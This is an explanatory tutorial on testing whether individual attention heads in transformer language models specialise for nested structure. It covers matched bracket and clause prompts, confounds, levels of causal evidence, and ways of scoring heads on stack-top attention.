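# Testing whether individual attention heads specialise for nested or compositional structure in language models

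## Attention heads, nesting and what "specialise" can mean

A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It computes this prediction through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use often, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

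Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, have assigned jobs to quite a few attention heads. One such job is handling nesting, which occurs in language and code when one unit sits inside another, such as a clause within a clause or a pair of brackets within a pair of brackets. A researcher may find a head that responds to nested text but not to the same material laid out in sequence, and report that the head specialises in nested structure. "Specialise" can mean that someone saw a pattern in the attention weights, or that someone worked out what the head computes, and evidence for the first is not nearly enough to establish the second.

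### How an attention head works

At every token position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all the layers pass information.

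A head working at position *i* multiplies the residual vector there by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at each position up to *i* by another matrix to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key gives that position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, the attention weights. A third matrix produces a value for each position, and the head averages the values by those weights. Last comes the output projection, which brings the average back to the size of the residual stream, where the model adds it in. Slightly simplified from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the whole thing is:

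$$\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O \qquad\text{where}\qquad a_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual vector at position *j*, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from *i* to *j*. The four $W$ matrices are the learned query, key, value and output projections, and $d_h$ is the dimension of the head's query, key and value vectors, often 64 or 128.

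In practice, a layer concatenates the outputs of all its heads and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting this matrix into one block per head and summing the separate products gives exactly the same answer. This equivalence is why we can speak of a single head's contribution. But the sum mixes the contributions, so no part of the layer's output belongs to one head.

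$W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the output-value circuit, which determines what the head moves from the positions it attends to. Either circuit could be sensitive to nesting. One head might attend to a different place when brackets nest. Another might keep the same attention pattern in nested and flat text, but move a vector that carries information about depth from an earlier layer. A plot of the attention weights would reveal only the first head's sensitivity to nesting.

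A large attention weight also does not imply a large effect. The weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so irrelevant tokens can receive large weights. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), Vig and Belinkov found that an average of 57 per cent of attention in GPT-2 small goes to the first token of the sentence. They called this null attention and excluded it from their analysis.

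### Nested and sequential structure

The strings `([{}])` and `()[]{}` contain the same six brackets, but the pairs are nested in the first and follow one another in the second.

English can also nest clauses or join them in sequence. "The keys that the man holds are old" has a clause inside a clause, while "The man holds the keys and they are old" joins two clauses with "and". In the nested sentence, "are" has to agree with "keys" across a clause that has its own singular subject and verb. If each subject is an opening bracket and its verb is the matching closing bracket, the nested sentence has the shape `([])` and the joined sentence `()[]`. Subject-verb agreement is the usual motivation for studying brackets. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) and *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*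 (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) both start from it.

Many papers use "hierarchical" to mean nested and "linear" to mean sequential, but "linear" can also describe rules that count words, which can mislead. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) compares ordinary sentences such as "Sheela thinks that the woman reads the chapter" with sentences built by such rules. One rule inserts "doesn't" at position 5, which gives "a woman reads a doesn't chapter". This contrast is very different from the one between embedding a clause with "that" and joining clauses with "and". No human language uses word-counting rules like these, so a component that separates the two grammars may only be separating familiar input from strange input. The researchers repeated the test with nonsense words to address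 this worry.

Bracket strings avoid some of this trouble because they contain nesting and little else, so researchers often use them. The set of correctly balanced bracket strings is called a Dyck language. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket, and Dyck-*k* has *k* types. Every balanced string is either empty or consists of an opening bracket, a balanced string, the matching closing bracket and another balanced string. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved in 1959 that any context-free language (roughly, any language whose grammar allows unlimited nesting of phrases) can be built from a Dyck language by simple operations.

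The depth at any point in a bracket string is the number of brackets still open, which equals the opening brackets so far minus the closing brackets so far. The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that has not yet closed. A stack is a pile in which each opening bracket goes on top and each closing bracket takes the top one off. In `([{}])`, the depth after each successive bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the stack top is `(`, `[`, `{`, `[`, `(` and then nothing, because the stack is empty.

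| Token just read | `(` | `[` | `{` | `}` | `]` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stack top | `(` | `[` | `{` | `[` | `(` | none |

In the fourth column, the latest opening bracket is `{`, but it has just closed. The stack top is `[`, so the only closing bracket the model may legally predict is `]`. A head that always attended to the latest opening bracket would go wrong here. It would rarely go wrong in `()[]{}`, where any open bracket is also the latest one. The first three columns also fail to distinguish attending to the latest opening bracket from attending to the stack top, so even a deeply nested prompt may contain only a few positions that separate the two rules.

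Finding a head that tracks nesting depth is also different from finding one that tracks the top of the stack. Counting is enough when there is only one bracket type, but with two or more, a count shows that a bracket is open without showing which type it is, as Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang point out in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020). Tracking depth is therefore not enough to solve Dyck-2. In real sentences, people rarely embed clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep, according to corpus work cited by Hewitt and colleagues, who therefore study bracket languages with a cap on depth.

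### Three things called composition

Nesting often travels under the name "compositional structure", and that word has two other uses in the same literature.

Compositional structure can mean composition of functions, f(g(x)). For example, if the task is to output the year a book's author was born, g maps the book's title to the author and f maps the author to the year. The input needs no nested structure and can be just the title. A model may also solve the task without computing the answer in two steps, so a compositional task doesn't show that the model composes. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) studies tasks of this form and finds both compositional processing and direct processing, in which the model reaches the answer without the intermediate step.

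In its other use, "composition" means that one head's output becomes part of a later head's input, which is possible because heads add their outputs to the residual stream that later layers read. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In Q-composition and K-composition, the earlier head affects the later head's queries or keys, which changes where it attends. In V-composition, the earlier head affects the values, which changes what the later head moves. All this can happen on text with no nested structure. Their main example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Induction heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

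Nesting may well require composition between heads, which complicates any claim about a single head. Yao and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can generate bracket strings of bounded depth. In their construction, the first layer computes the depth at each token, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Someone who inspected only the second layer would find a head that accurately picks out this bracket, and might credit that head with computing the depth as well.

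### Where the idea came from

The idea that single heads follow grammar comes from work done between 2018 and 2020, mostly on BERT, a Google model that reads a sentence in both directions at once. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) used each of BERT's 144 heads as a classifier, without further training. For every word, it took the other word that received the most attention and checked that choice against annotated grammar. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 per cent accuracy, while the best rule of the form "always pick the word *n* places away" scored 40.0. But for noun compounds, the best head scored 70.4 and the best fixed rule 70.2. Over all relations, the best single head scored 34.5 per cent, against 26.3 for always choosing the next word.

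Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, added a BERT with random weights as a further baseline and reached a similar conclusion, that some heads specialise in particular relations but none parses whole sentences. The complete trees they extracted from the attention weights were not much better than a trivial tree in which every word attaches to its neighbour. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey, also reports that no single head contains the complete syntactic tree.

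Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each GPT-2 head's attention connects grammatically related words. Head 11 in layer 4 scored highest, at 0.42, and its attention also varied least with the content of the text. This head only attends to the previous token, and adjacent words in their corpus had a 42 per cent chance of being grammatically related, which explains its score.

All of this evidence is now old, and it was never quite about nesting, because a verb has the same relation to its object in a flat clause as in an embedded one. More recently, in *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers published up to July 2025. Of the 140 that looked at internal mechanisms, 79 per cent reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. The reviewers accept that the knowledge is there, even allowing for journals' preference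 for positive results, but they are much less satisfied with the explanations. They classify 81 per cent of the work as purely observational and conclude that the field still understands little of how these representations support the model's computation.

### Five levels of claim

"This head specialises in nesting" can have any of the meanings listed below. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses a similar five-step ladder to grade results on GPT-2.

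| Level | What it says about the head | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Its activity differs between nested and sequential text | Measurements on both, with baselines for word position and distance |
| Decodability | Its output contains enough information to recover depth or the stack top | A classifier that recovers them on new text, and does worse on a model with random weights |
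| Intervention effect | Changing the head changes the model's output on nested text | Ablation (removing or replacing the head's contribution) or activation patching (copying an activation in from another run) |
| Specificity | The effect is particular to nesting | The same intervention on matched sequential text and on other heads |
| Mechanism | We know what the head computes | An account of what it attends to and what it moves, which predicts its behaviour on new inputs and survives interventions on each part |

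Vig and Belinkov's previous-token head shows how weak correlation can be as evidence. For nesting, decodability may not be much stronger. The brackets are in the prompt, so a head that merely passes token information along could carry enough for a classifier to work out the depth. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), on claims about how models explain themselves, makes the general point that a search for the place where a variable is easiest to read tends to land early in the network and close to the tokens that state it. Graichen and colleagues report that models handle some grammatical phenomena clearly better than others, yet decoding studies succeed at about the same rate for all of them. If decoding measured what models use, one would expect its success rate to differ too.

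Interventions break this deadlock, but they support weaker claims than people tend to make. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence into computer scientist Judea Pearl's three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened on the same input if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. Correlation and decodability are both evidence of association. A successful ablation shows that intervening on a head changes the output under the tested conditions, but not that the head is *the* mechanism or that the result carries over to other inputs. For example, if a head carries the number of every subject to its verb, removing it would damage agreement in both flat and nested sentences, so the damage in nested sentences would not show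 that the head specialises for nesting.

Specificity is the lowest level at which "specialises in nesting" is a fair description, because it is the first that compares the effect on nesting with the effect on anything else. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made this comparison by ablating the components most important for nested grammars, then an equal number important for positional grammars, then an equal number chosen at random, and measuring accuracy on both kinds of grammar each time. Their components were single dimensions of a layer's output, so the result does not directly apply to attention heads. A clear effect can still fail this test. In *What Would Falsify It?*, swapping activations in the open model Qwen3-8B produced a statistically solid change that fell short of the specificity threshold by one to two orders of magnitude.

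Establishing the mechanism is harder still, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that examining one head can ever settle it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) works out which two-layer transformers predict Dyck strings optimally ("myopic" means examining components one at a time). Given a minimal first layer, the second layer's attention must satisfy a balance condition, and patterns that look nothing like a stack can satisfy it. The transformers trained for the study typically did not show a stack-like pattern. A head without that pattern may therefore belong to a network that handles nesting well.

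## Building prompts that differ only in nesting

To show that a head's effect is specific to nesting, a researcher has to make the same measurement on text without nesting. Researchers usually do this with a matched prompt pair, two prompts that differ in nesting but are otherwise as similar as possible. Changing the structure always changes something else, such as the order of the tokens, so the researcher decides which other differences to remove and tests the remaining ones with further prompts.

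### A pair of bracket strings

Suppose a model reads strings of round and square brackets, with `x` as a filler token, and has to predict the next closing bracket.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Next closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | `x` | `x` | `(` | `[` | `]` | `x` | `)` |
| Sequential | `[` | `]` | `(` | `x` | `x` | `x` | `)` |

In both prompts, `(` is the only bracket still open at the end, so it is at the top of the stack and the depth is 1. The pair `[ ]` opens and closes inside the round bracket in the nested prompt, and before the round bracket opens in the sequential prompt.

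If a head always attends to the latest opening bracket, it attends to `[` in the nested prompt, which leads to the wrong answer, and to `(` in the sequential prompt, which leads to the right one. A head that tracks the top of the stack attends to `(` in both prompts, so the pair distinguishes the two kinds of head.

The head that tracks the top of the stack attends to the correct bracket in both prompts, while the recency head does so only in the sequential one. Searching for the heads whose attention differs most between the two prompts would therefore find the recency head and miss the one that handles nesting correctly. It is safer to look for heads that attend to the correct bracket in both prompts, then test whether removing them hurts performance more in the nested prompt, where recency doesn't identify the correct bracket.

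### The confounds

| What should match | What could pass for an effect of nesting otherwise | In the bracket pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length | In a longer prompt, the head divides its attention among more tokens | Six tokens each |
| Token counts | The head responds to the number of brackets | Three `x` and one each of `(`, `[` and `]` |
| Position of the relevant token | The head attends to a fixed place in the prompt | `(` is third in both |
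| Distance to the answer | The head attends a fixed number of tokens back | `(` is three tokens before the last in both |
| Last token | The head's query comes from this token, so a different token can change where the head attends | `x` in both |
| Correct answer | The head raises the probability of one particular bracket | `)` in both |
| Familiarity from training | The model has seen one kind of string more often | Unknown; compare the probabilities the model gives the two strings |
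| Difficulty | The model is less sure of its answer in one prompt | Unknown; compare accuracy and confidence |

A real model's tokenizer may merge two brackets into one token or split a rare word into three, so the researcher has to count tokens after tokenization.

A good set of prompts matches the prompts within each pair but varies, across pairs, both the bracket's position and its distance from the end. If `(` always comes third, a head that attends to the third token gets a perfect score. Adding fillers at the front moves the bracket later without changing its distance from the end, and adding them at the end increases that distance without changing its position.

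Word position can confound these tests because many heads simply attend to the previous token. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model choose between two meanings of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, one head gave the informative word an average attention weight of 0.76. But that word always came directly before the noun, so a head that only attends to the previous token would have done just as well. They therefore subtracted each head's usual attention to the previous token, put words between the clue and the noun ("gaseous kind of atmosphere"), and used verbs instead of adjectives as the clue. The candidate heads in Pythia-14M did poorly on these tests, while several in the larger Pythia-410M passed.

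*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar case with structured sequences. Using one head of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a classifier could identify which higher-level chunk of the sequence the model was processing with over 90 per cent accuracy. That head attends to the previous token. Chains of such heads can carry distant context forward, so it may well help the model handle structure, but its own attention follows a positional rule.

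### What the bracket pair leaves open

The closed pair `[ ]` comes just before the final `x` in the nested prompt but at the start of the sequential one. A head that responds to any recent interruption would therefore behave differently on the two prompts even if it were insensitive to nesting.

One way to check is to replace `[ ]` with two ordinary tokens from the model's training data, which gives `x x ( a b x` and `a b ( x x x`. Neither prompt is nested, but the interruption moves just as before. If the head's score changes as much as it did with brackets, the head is responding to the interruption. Another check is to keep the closed pair nested but change its position, as in `x x ( [ ] x x x` and `x x ( x x [ ] x`. A head that tracks the stack top should attend to `(` in both.

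Several other wrong rules also pass the original pair, and each needs its own variant.

| Nested | Sequential | Answer | Rule that the variant catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x x [ ( ) x` | `( ) [ x x x` | `]` | Always attend to `(` |
| `x x x x ( [ ] x` | `x x [ ] ( x x x` | `)` | Always attend to the third token |
| `x x ( [ { } x` | `{ } ( [ x x x` | `]` | Attend to the outermost open bracket, or count each bracket type separately |

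The last row matters most. In the original pair, only one bracket is open at the end, so a model can find the answer by counting round and square brackets separately, without tracking their order. When both `(` and `[` are open, the counts are one each, so the model can't tell from them which has to close first. Training data can have the same ambiguity. In *Patterning* (2026), the training strings fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule.

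Varying the symbols also helps. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses eight patterns of eight symbols each. ABCDDCBA nests four pairs of letters, and ABBACDDC puts two smaller nests side by side. The letters stand for symbols from several alphabets, so a head that responds to particular symbols will not respond every time the pattern appears. Every query ends in "Answer:", which keeps the last token fixed.

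### Clauses joined by "and" and by "that"

English gives the researcher less freedom than brackets do, because words have meanings and grammar restricts their order. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, got close with 50,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in their conjunctions:

- Sequential: "Quinn is rejoicing and the surgeon is doubting and the driver is faltering."
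- Nested: "Quinn is rejoicing that the surgeon is doubting that the driver is faltering."

The verb in every clause except the last comes from a list of 17 verbs, such as "doubting", that can either stand alone or take a "that" clause. This makes both versions grammatical with the same words in the same places. No noun or verb occurs twice in a sentence. Each sentence in the main set has four clauses, and deleting clauses from the middle gives shorter sentences with three and two.

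These pairs match in length, position and last word, but they differ in the conjunction. A head that attends to the word "that" wherever it occurs would therefore look like a specialist in nesting. A third version with "or" helps check for this, because it changes the word but keeps the structure flat. If a head separates "or" from "and" as strongly as it separates "that" from "and", it is probably responding to the words rather than the nesting.

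Baroni and colleagues made this comparison for whole layers rather than heads. They measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's vectors vary. It was highest for "that", which fits an effect of nesting. But it was also higher for "or" than for "and" in five of the six models, so changing a conjunction has some effect by itself. One could also use "that" without a subordinate clause, as in "Quinn is rejoicing and that surgeon is doubting", to see whether the word alone activates the head.

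The gap between the two kinds of sentence also depended on the number of clauses. With four clauses it was clear in all six models, with three it was usually smaller, and with two it was slight or absent. A test that used only two-clause sentences might miss a real effect. But longer sentences also contain more words, so the researcher needs both kinds at every length and should look for a gap that grows with the number of clauses.

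The "that" sentences are still harder to predict than the "and" sentences. Their average surprisal (the negative log probability of each token, here in nats) was higher in all six models, for example 5.65 versus 5.39 in Llama-3-8B and 7.62 versus 6.86 in Gemma-2-9B. A head that responds to unexpected text of any kind could therefore produce the same contrast as one that responds to nesting. A researcher could keep only the pairs with nearly equal surprisal, or check whether surprisal also predicts the head's response among the "and" sentences, where nothing is nested.

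It isn't settled whether these "that" sentences should count as nested. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) used the Italian for "The son says that the boy loves" as its *sequential* condition. One clause does sit inside another, but the verb for "son" comes before "boy" appears. In the paper's nested sentences, such as "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", another subject and verb come between "boys" and its verb, "know". Both uses of "nested" are reasonable. But a head that tracks clause depth and a head that keeps a subject's number until its verb arrives would give different results on the same prompts, so a report has to specify what is nested.

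Baroni and colleagues have a second set of pairs for subjects separated from their verbs by a relative clause. One sentence is "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", and its partner, "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", has the relative clause at the end. Both sentences use the same words and end with the same one, but "potters" is five words before "were" in the first and two words before it in the second.

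Adding filler words can increase the distance between a subject and its verb without changing the depth of nesting. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the amount of filler and the number of intervening nouns independently. "Some teachers that the tailor admires walk" and "the grandmas that some engineers loudly carefully and boldly help smile" each have one embedded clause, but both subjects in the second sentence are further from their verbs. If a head responds differently to these two sentences, the difference cannot be due to depth.

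### Familiar words and familiar structures

A model can often interpret a nested sentence correctly without using its structure. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", it's enough to know that cats meow. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They wrote plausible sentences with one to six embedded clauses and paired them with sentences that had the same structure but the verbs attached to the wrong nouns, such as a doctor who patrols and a lawyer who diagnoses. Without extended reasoning, three 2025 models did about equally well on both kinds when there were one or two embedded clauses. With three or more, they did better on the plausible sentences, and with six the average gap was more than nine percentage points.

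The gap was 27.6 points for the question "What did X do?" but only 1.8 for questions such as "What did the entity that was chased do?", which make the model follow a dependency through the sentence. Questions of the second kind are probably better for a behavioural test of nesting. The implausible sentences also contain rarer combinations of words, as Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap doesn't isolate plausibility.

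Nonsense words go further. The researcher keeps the words and endings that carry the grammar, such as "the", "that", "are" and the plural *-s*, and replaces the rest with invented stems, as in "The wugs that the dax blicks are old". Real-world knowledge about wugs can't help. A few precautions are needed:

- Invented words often split into several tokens, so the stems should have the same number of tokens as each other.
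- Both prompts in a pair should use the same stems.
- Each stem should take different roles across the set, in case the model treats one as a typical noun or verb.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used nonsense words in their English, Italian and Japanese grammars. If a head responds to nesting with ordinary words but not with invented ones, it may depend on familiar word combinations. The model may also no longer process the sentence as English, so the researcher has to check the model's accuracy again on the nonsense version.

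Using nonsense words doesn't make a nested structure any more familiar to the model. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, searched the web text used to train Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, for sentences built like "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts know". None of the test sentences appeared, and a looser search for the general pattern found only 181 matches. Of the 50 matches Lampinen read, 43 were nested, all 50 began with a singular noun, and 40 began with "The fact that the". The model had therefore seen this structure mostly with a singular first noun, and often in a stock phrase. That imbalance may explain a difference between results on singular and plural versions of a nested prompt.

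### Why one template is not enough

Fifty thousand sentences built from one template all have their clause boundaries in the same places, so they can show that a result holds for many different words but not that it holds for other ways of nesting.

Testing only one sentence structure can suggest a general pattern that doesn't exist. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) gives an example. It tested eleven models on agreement attraction, in which a nearby noun with the wrong number makes a wrong verb seem more acceptable, as in "The slogan on the posters were". When the nearby noun was in a prepositional phrase, as it is here, all eleven models showed the effect, and their results mostly agreed about where it should be absent. When the verb was inside a relative clause, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote", the models'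 results differed, and some effects went in the opposite direction from what the theory allows.

Von der Malsburg and Padó recommend testing several constructions, along with related control constructions, in several models. They were comparing models with human reading times, not studying heads, but their advice applies here too. For nesting in English, the constructions could be relative clauses, "that" clauses and prepositional phrases, each with its own sequential match.

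Paraphrases are a stricter test because they change the wording but keep the meaning and the nesting. For example, "The waiter that Bill humiliated was snickering" can become "The waiter that was humiliated by Bill was snickering". Both sentences have one relative clause inside the main clause. If the head responds to only one of them, nesting alone does not explain its response. Results should be reported separately for each template, because a large effect on one template can raise the average enough to hide failures on several others.

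### Can the model do the task?

Before testing any head, the researcher has to show that the model gets the nested prompts right. If the model already fails, removing a head can't reveal much about how it succeeds. This check is necessary even for simple brackets. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found that models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters still made errors in balancing parentheses, and some had an accuracy of 0 per cent on some tasks.

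Average accuracy can also be misleading. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested nested agreement in GPT-2 models of several sizes, using sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are". They compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verb, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The models were nearly perfect on the inner verb, "holds", but their accuracy on it fell below chance when the researchers added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are".

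The models fell below chance on the inner verb only when the outer noun was plural, the inner noun was singular and the noun in the added phrase was plural. An example is "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", where the next verb should be singular. The models stayed above chance on the outer verb, which is further from its subject, so distance alone doesn't explain the failure.

Lampinen objected that the comparison with people was unfair. The human participants in the earlier experiment had instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback, while the models saw each sentence without context. So Lampinen put a few correct sentences with different vocabulary before the test sentence and ran the task on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In the hardest condition, the error rate on the inner verb was 91.8 per cent with no examples, 19.2 with two and 15.8 with eight. The two examples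 came from the easier, shorter kind of sentence. Eight examples without nested relative clauses also brought the error rate well below chance and below the human rate, so the model did not need to see the nested structure first.

An error rate of 91.8 per cent is much worse than guessing, which means that the model was systematically choosing the plural. Lampinen's figures for the other conditions without examples suggest why:

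| Outer noun | Inner noun | Noun in the added phrase | Errors on the inner verb, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | singular | 25.3% |
| plural | singular | singular | 40.8% |
| singular | singular | plural | 72.0% |
| plural | singular | plural | 91.8% |

The correct verb is singular in every row. A plural noun just before the verb caused more errors than a plural outer noun, and the model made errors even when all three nouns were singular. Much of the failure therefore looks like a preference for plural verbs combined with interference from a neighbouring noun, and both could occur in a sentence with no relative clause. The right sequential match would keep the interfering phrase, as in "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", which Lakretz and colleagues already used in 2020.

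With eight examples in the prompt, nesting had an effect of its own. Adding two more plural phrases before the verb raised the error rate in the hardest condition from 15.8 to 19.5 per cent, but adding another level of embedding raised it to 38.7 per cent.

Lampinen argues convincingly that transformers can handle these sentences, and Lappin's (2026) review, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, also concludes that language models now exceed people on agreement. The human advantage may also have been smaller than it seemed. When Lampinen reanalysed the original data, participants did not clearly beat chance the first time they encountered the hardest sentences after training.

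The examples are part of the prompt, so a head can attend to them. Both prompts in a pair should therefore have exactly the same examples, with no words from the test sentences and a balance of singular and plural nouns. Lampinen saw more errors when a random mixture of examples upset that balance. Scoring the heads with and without examples is also worthwhile, provided the model can do the task both ways.

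Newer models do much better on double embedding. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, asked questions about sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". Their prompts included examples, but none with the structures being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 answered 98 per cent correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 90 per cent. People, who saw the words one at a time, answered 32.3 per cent correctly. At greater depths, extended reasoning helps a lot. In the tests by Madhusudan and colleagues, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 43.0 to 91.9 per cent on the easiest questions about implausible sentences with six embeddings.

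Outside researchers can't inspect the heads of those closed models, though, and scores vary much more among open models of the size they usually study. On the doubly embedded sentences, Amouyal and colleagues report 79 per cent for Qwen-3 (14 billion parameters), 61 per cent for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 (11 billion) and 35 per cent for Gemma-3 (4 billion). A good score for GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that a smaller model is a suitable subject. Even when a model gets nearly everything right on both nested and matched sentences, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers may be much closer on the nested ones, so the researcher should compare these probabilities as well as the accuracy.

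## Finding candidate heads from their attention patterns and weights

GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 1,200 attention heads. Researchers rarely study that many closely, so they usually give every head a score that takes little compute and study only the few that score highest.

A head's score is hard to interpret without a chance level, the score it would get if it were not sensitive to nesting. Uniform attention gives one such level, but it is a weak baseline because many real heads attend mostly to the previous token or the first token, and either pattern alone can produce a high score.

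### Attention mass on the stack top

The most direct score is the average attention weight that a head gives to the stack top. The inputs are bracket strings in which the researcher has worked out the stack top at every position:

$$S=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} a_{i,\,\text{top}(i)}$$

Here *P* is the set of positions where at least one bracket is open. Uniform attention would give the stack top a weight of 1/*i* at position *i*, which is 0.25 at the fourth token and 0.05 at the twentieth. A score of 0.2 is therefore poor on short strings but respectable on long ones.

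The choice of positions matters more. A head that always attends to the latest opening bracket, even after it has been closed, still scores 0.6 over the five positions in `([{}])` where a bracket is open. Scoring only at closing brackets that leave another bracket open, here the fourth and fifth positions, fixes this because that head then scores zero.

A head that always attends to the first token could still score up to 0.5 on these two positions without tracking anything, because the stack top at the fifth position is `(`, the first token of the string. Putting a start symbol or some filler in front of every string solves this.

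An average weight can also hide how often the head attends mainly to the right token. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked at the largest weight instead. They call attention compatible with a stack if, after every closing bracket that leaves another bracket open, at least one of the layer's four heads puts its largest weight on the stack top. Read literally, this definition lets different heads succeed at different brackets, so it tests the layer rather than a single head. The code printed beside it is stricter and checks one attention map at a time.

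Checking only whether the stack top gets the largest attention weight can give odd results. A head with 0.3 on the stack top and 0.1 on each of seven other tokens passes, while a head with 0.45 on the stack top and 0.55 on the start symbol fails. It is worth also reporting the weight on the stack top.

The same kind of score works for words. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They looked for heads that, in at least 80 per cent of sentences, put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary verb (here "does") just before the question begins. If a head spread its attention evenly over a sentence of this length, "does" would get about 0.09.

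In all the sentences used for scoring, the main auxiliary was also the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary regardless of clause structure would get a perfect score. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" can distinguish such a head from one that tracks the main auxiliary, because the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main auxiliary is "does".

### A threshold test for misplaced closing brackets

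Li and colleagues also devised a test for strings with one type of bracket and applied it to 270 small models. They checked whether a head marks the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, which they call violations because a correctly nested string has none.

The test uses the attention weights from the end-of-sequence token to each bracket. A head passes on a string if some threshold separates the weights on violations from those on all other positions, whether the violations get the larger or the smaller weights. A head qualifies if it passes on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

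In `())(()`, only the third position is a violation. The weights below are made up, and the rest of each row's attention goes to the start and end tokens.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| Opening minus closing | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Head A, passes | 0.05 | 0.08 | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Head B, passes | 0.15 | 0.12 | **0.02** | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
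| Head C, fails | 0.05 | 0.08 | **0.20** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

In head A, only position 3 has an attention weight above 0.2, and in head B, only position 3 has a weight below 0.1. No single threshold isolates position 3 in head C, because position 6 has a weight at least as high and another position has a lower one.

Because the threshold can change from string to string, only the ranking of the weights matters. A head that puts a weight of 0.121 on the violation and 0.120 everywhere else would pass, though the difference could hardly affect the model's output.

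The chance level follows from the same fact. If a string has *n* brackets and *v* violations, and the weights fall in random order, the probability of passing is

$$\frac{2}{\binom{n}{v}}$$

The factor of 2 appears because either direction counts. A head with random weights therefore passes `())(()` with probability 2/6, or one time in three. With three violations among six brackets, the probability would be one in ten. A pass on one short string is weak evidence, but a head with random weights has almost no chance of passing 80 per cent of a large and varied set.

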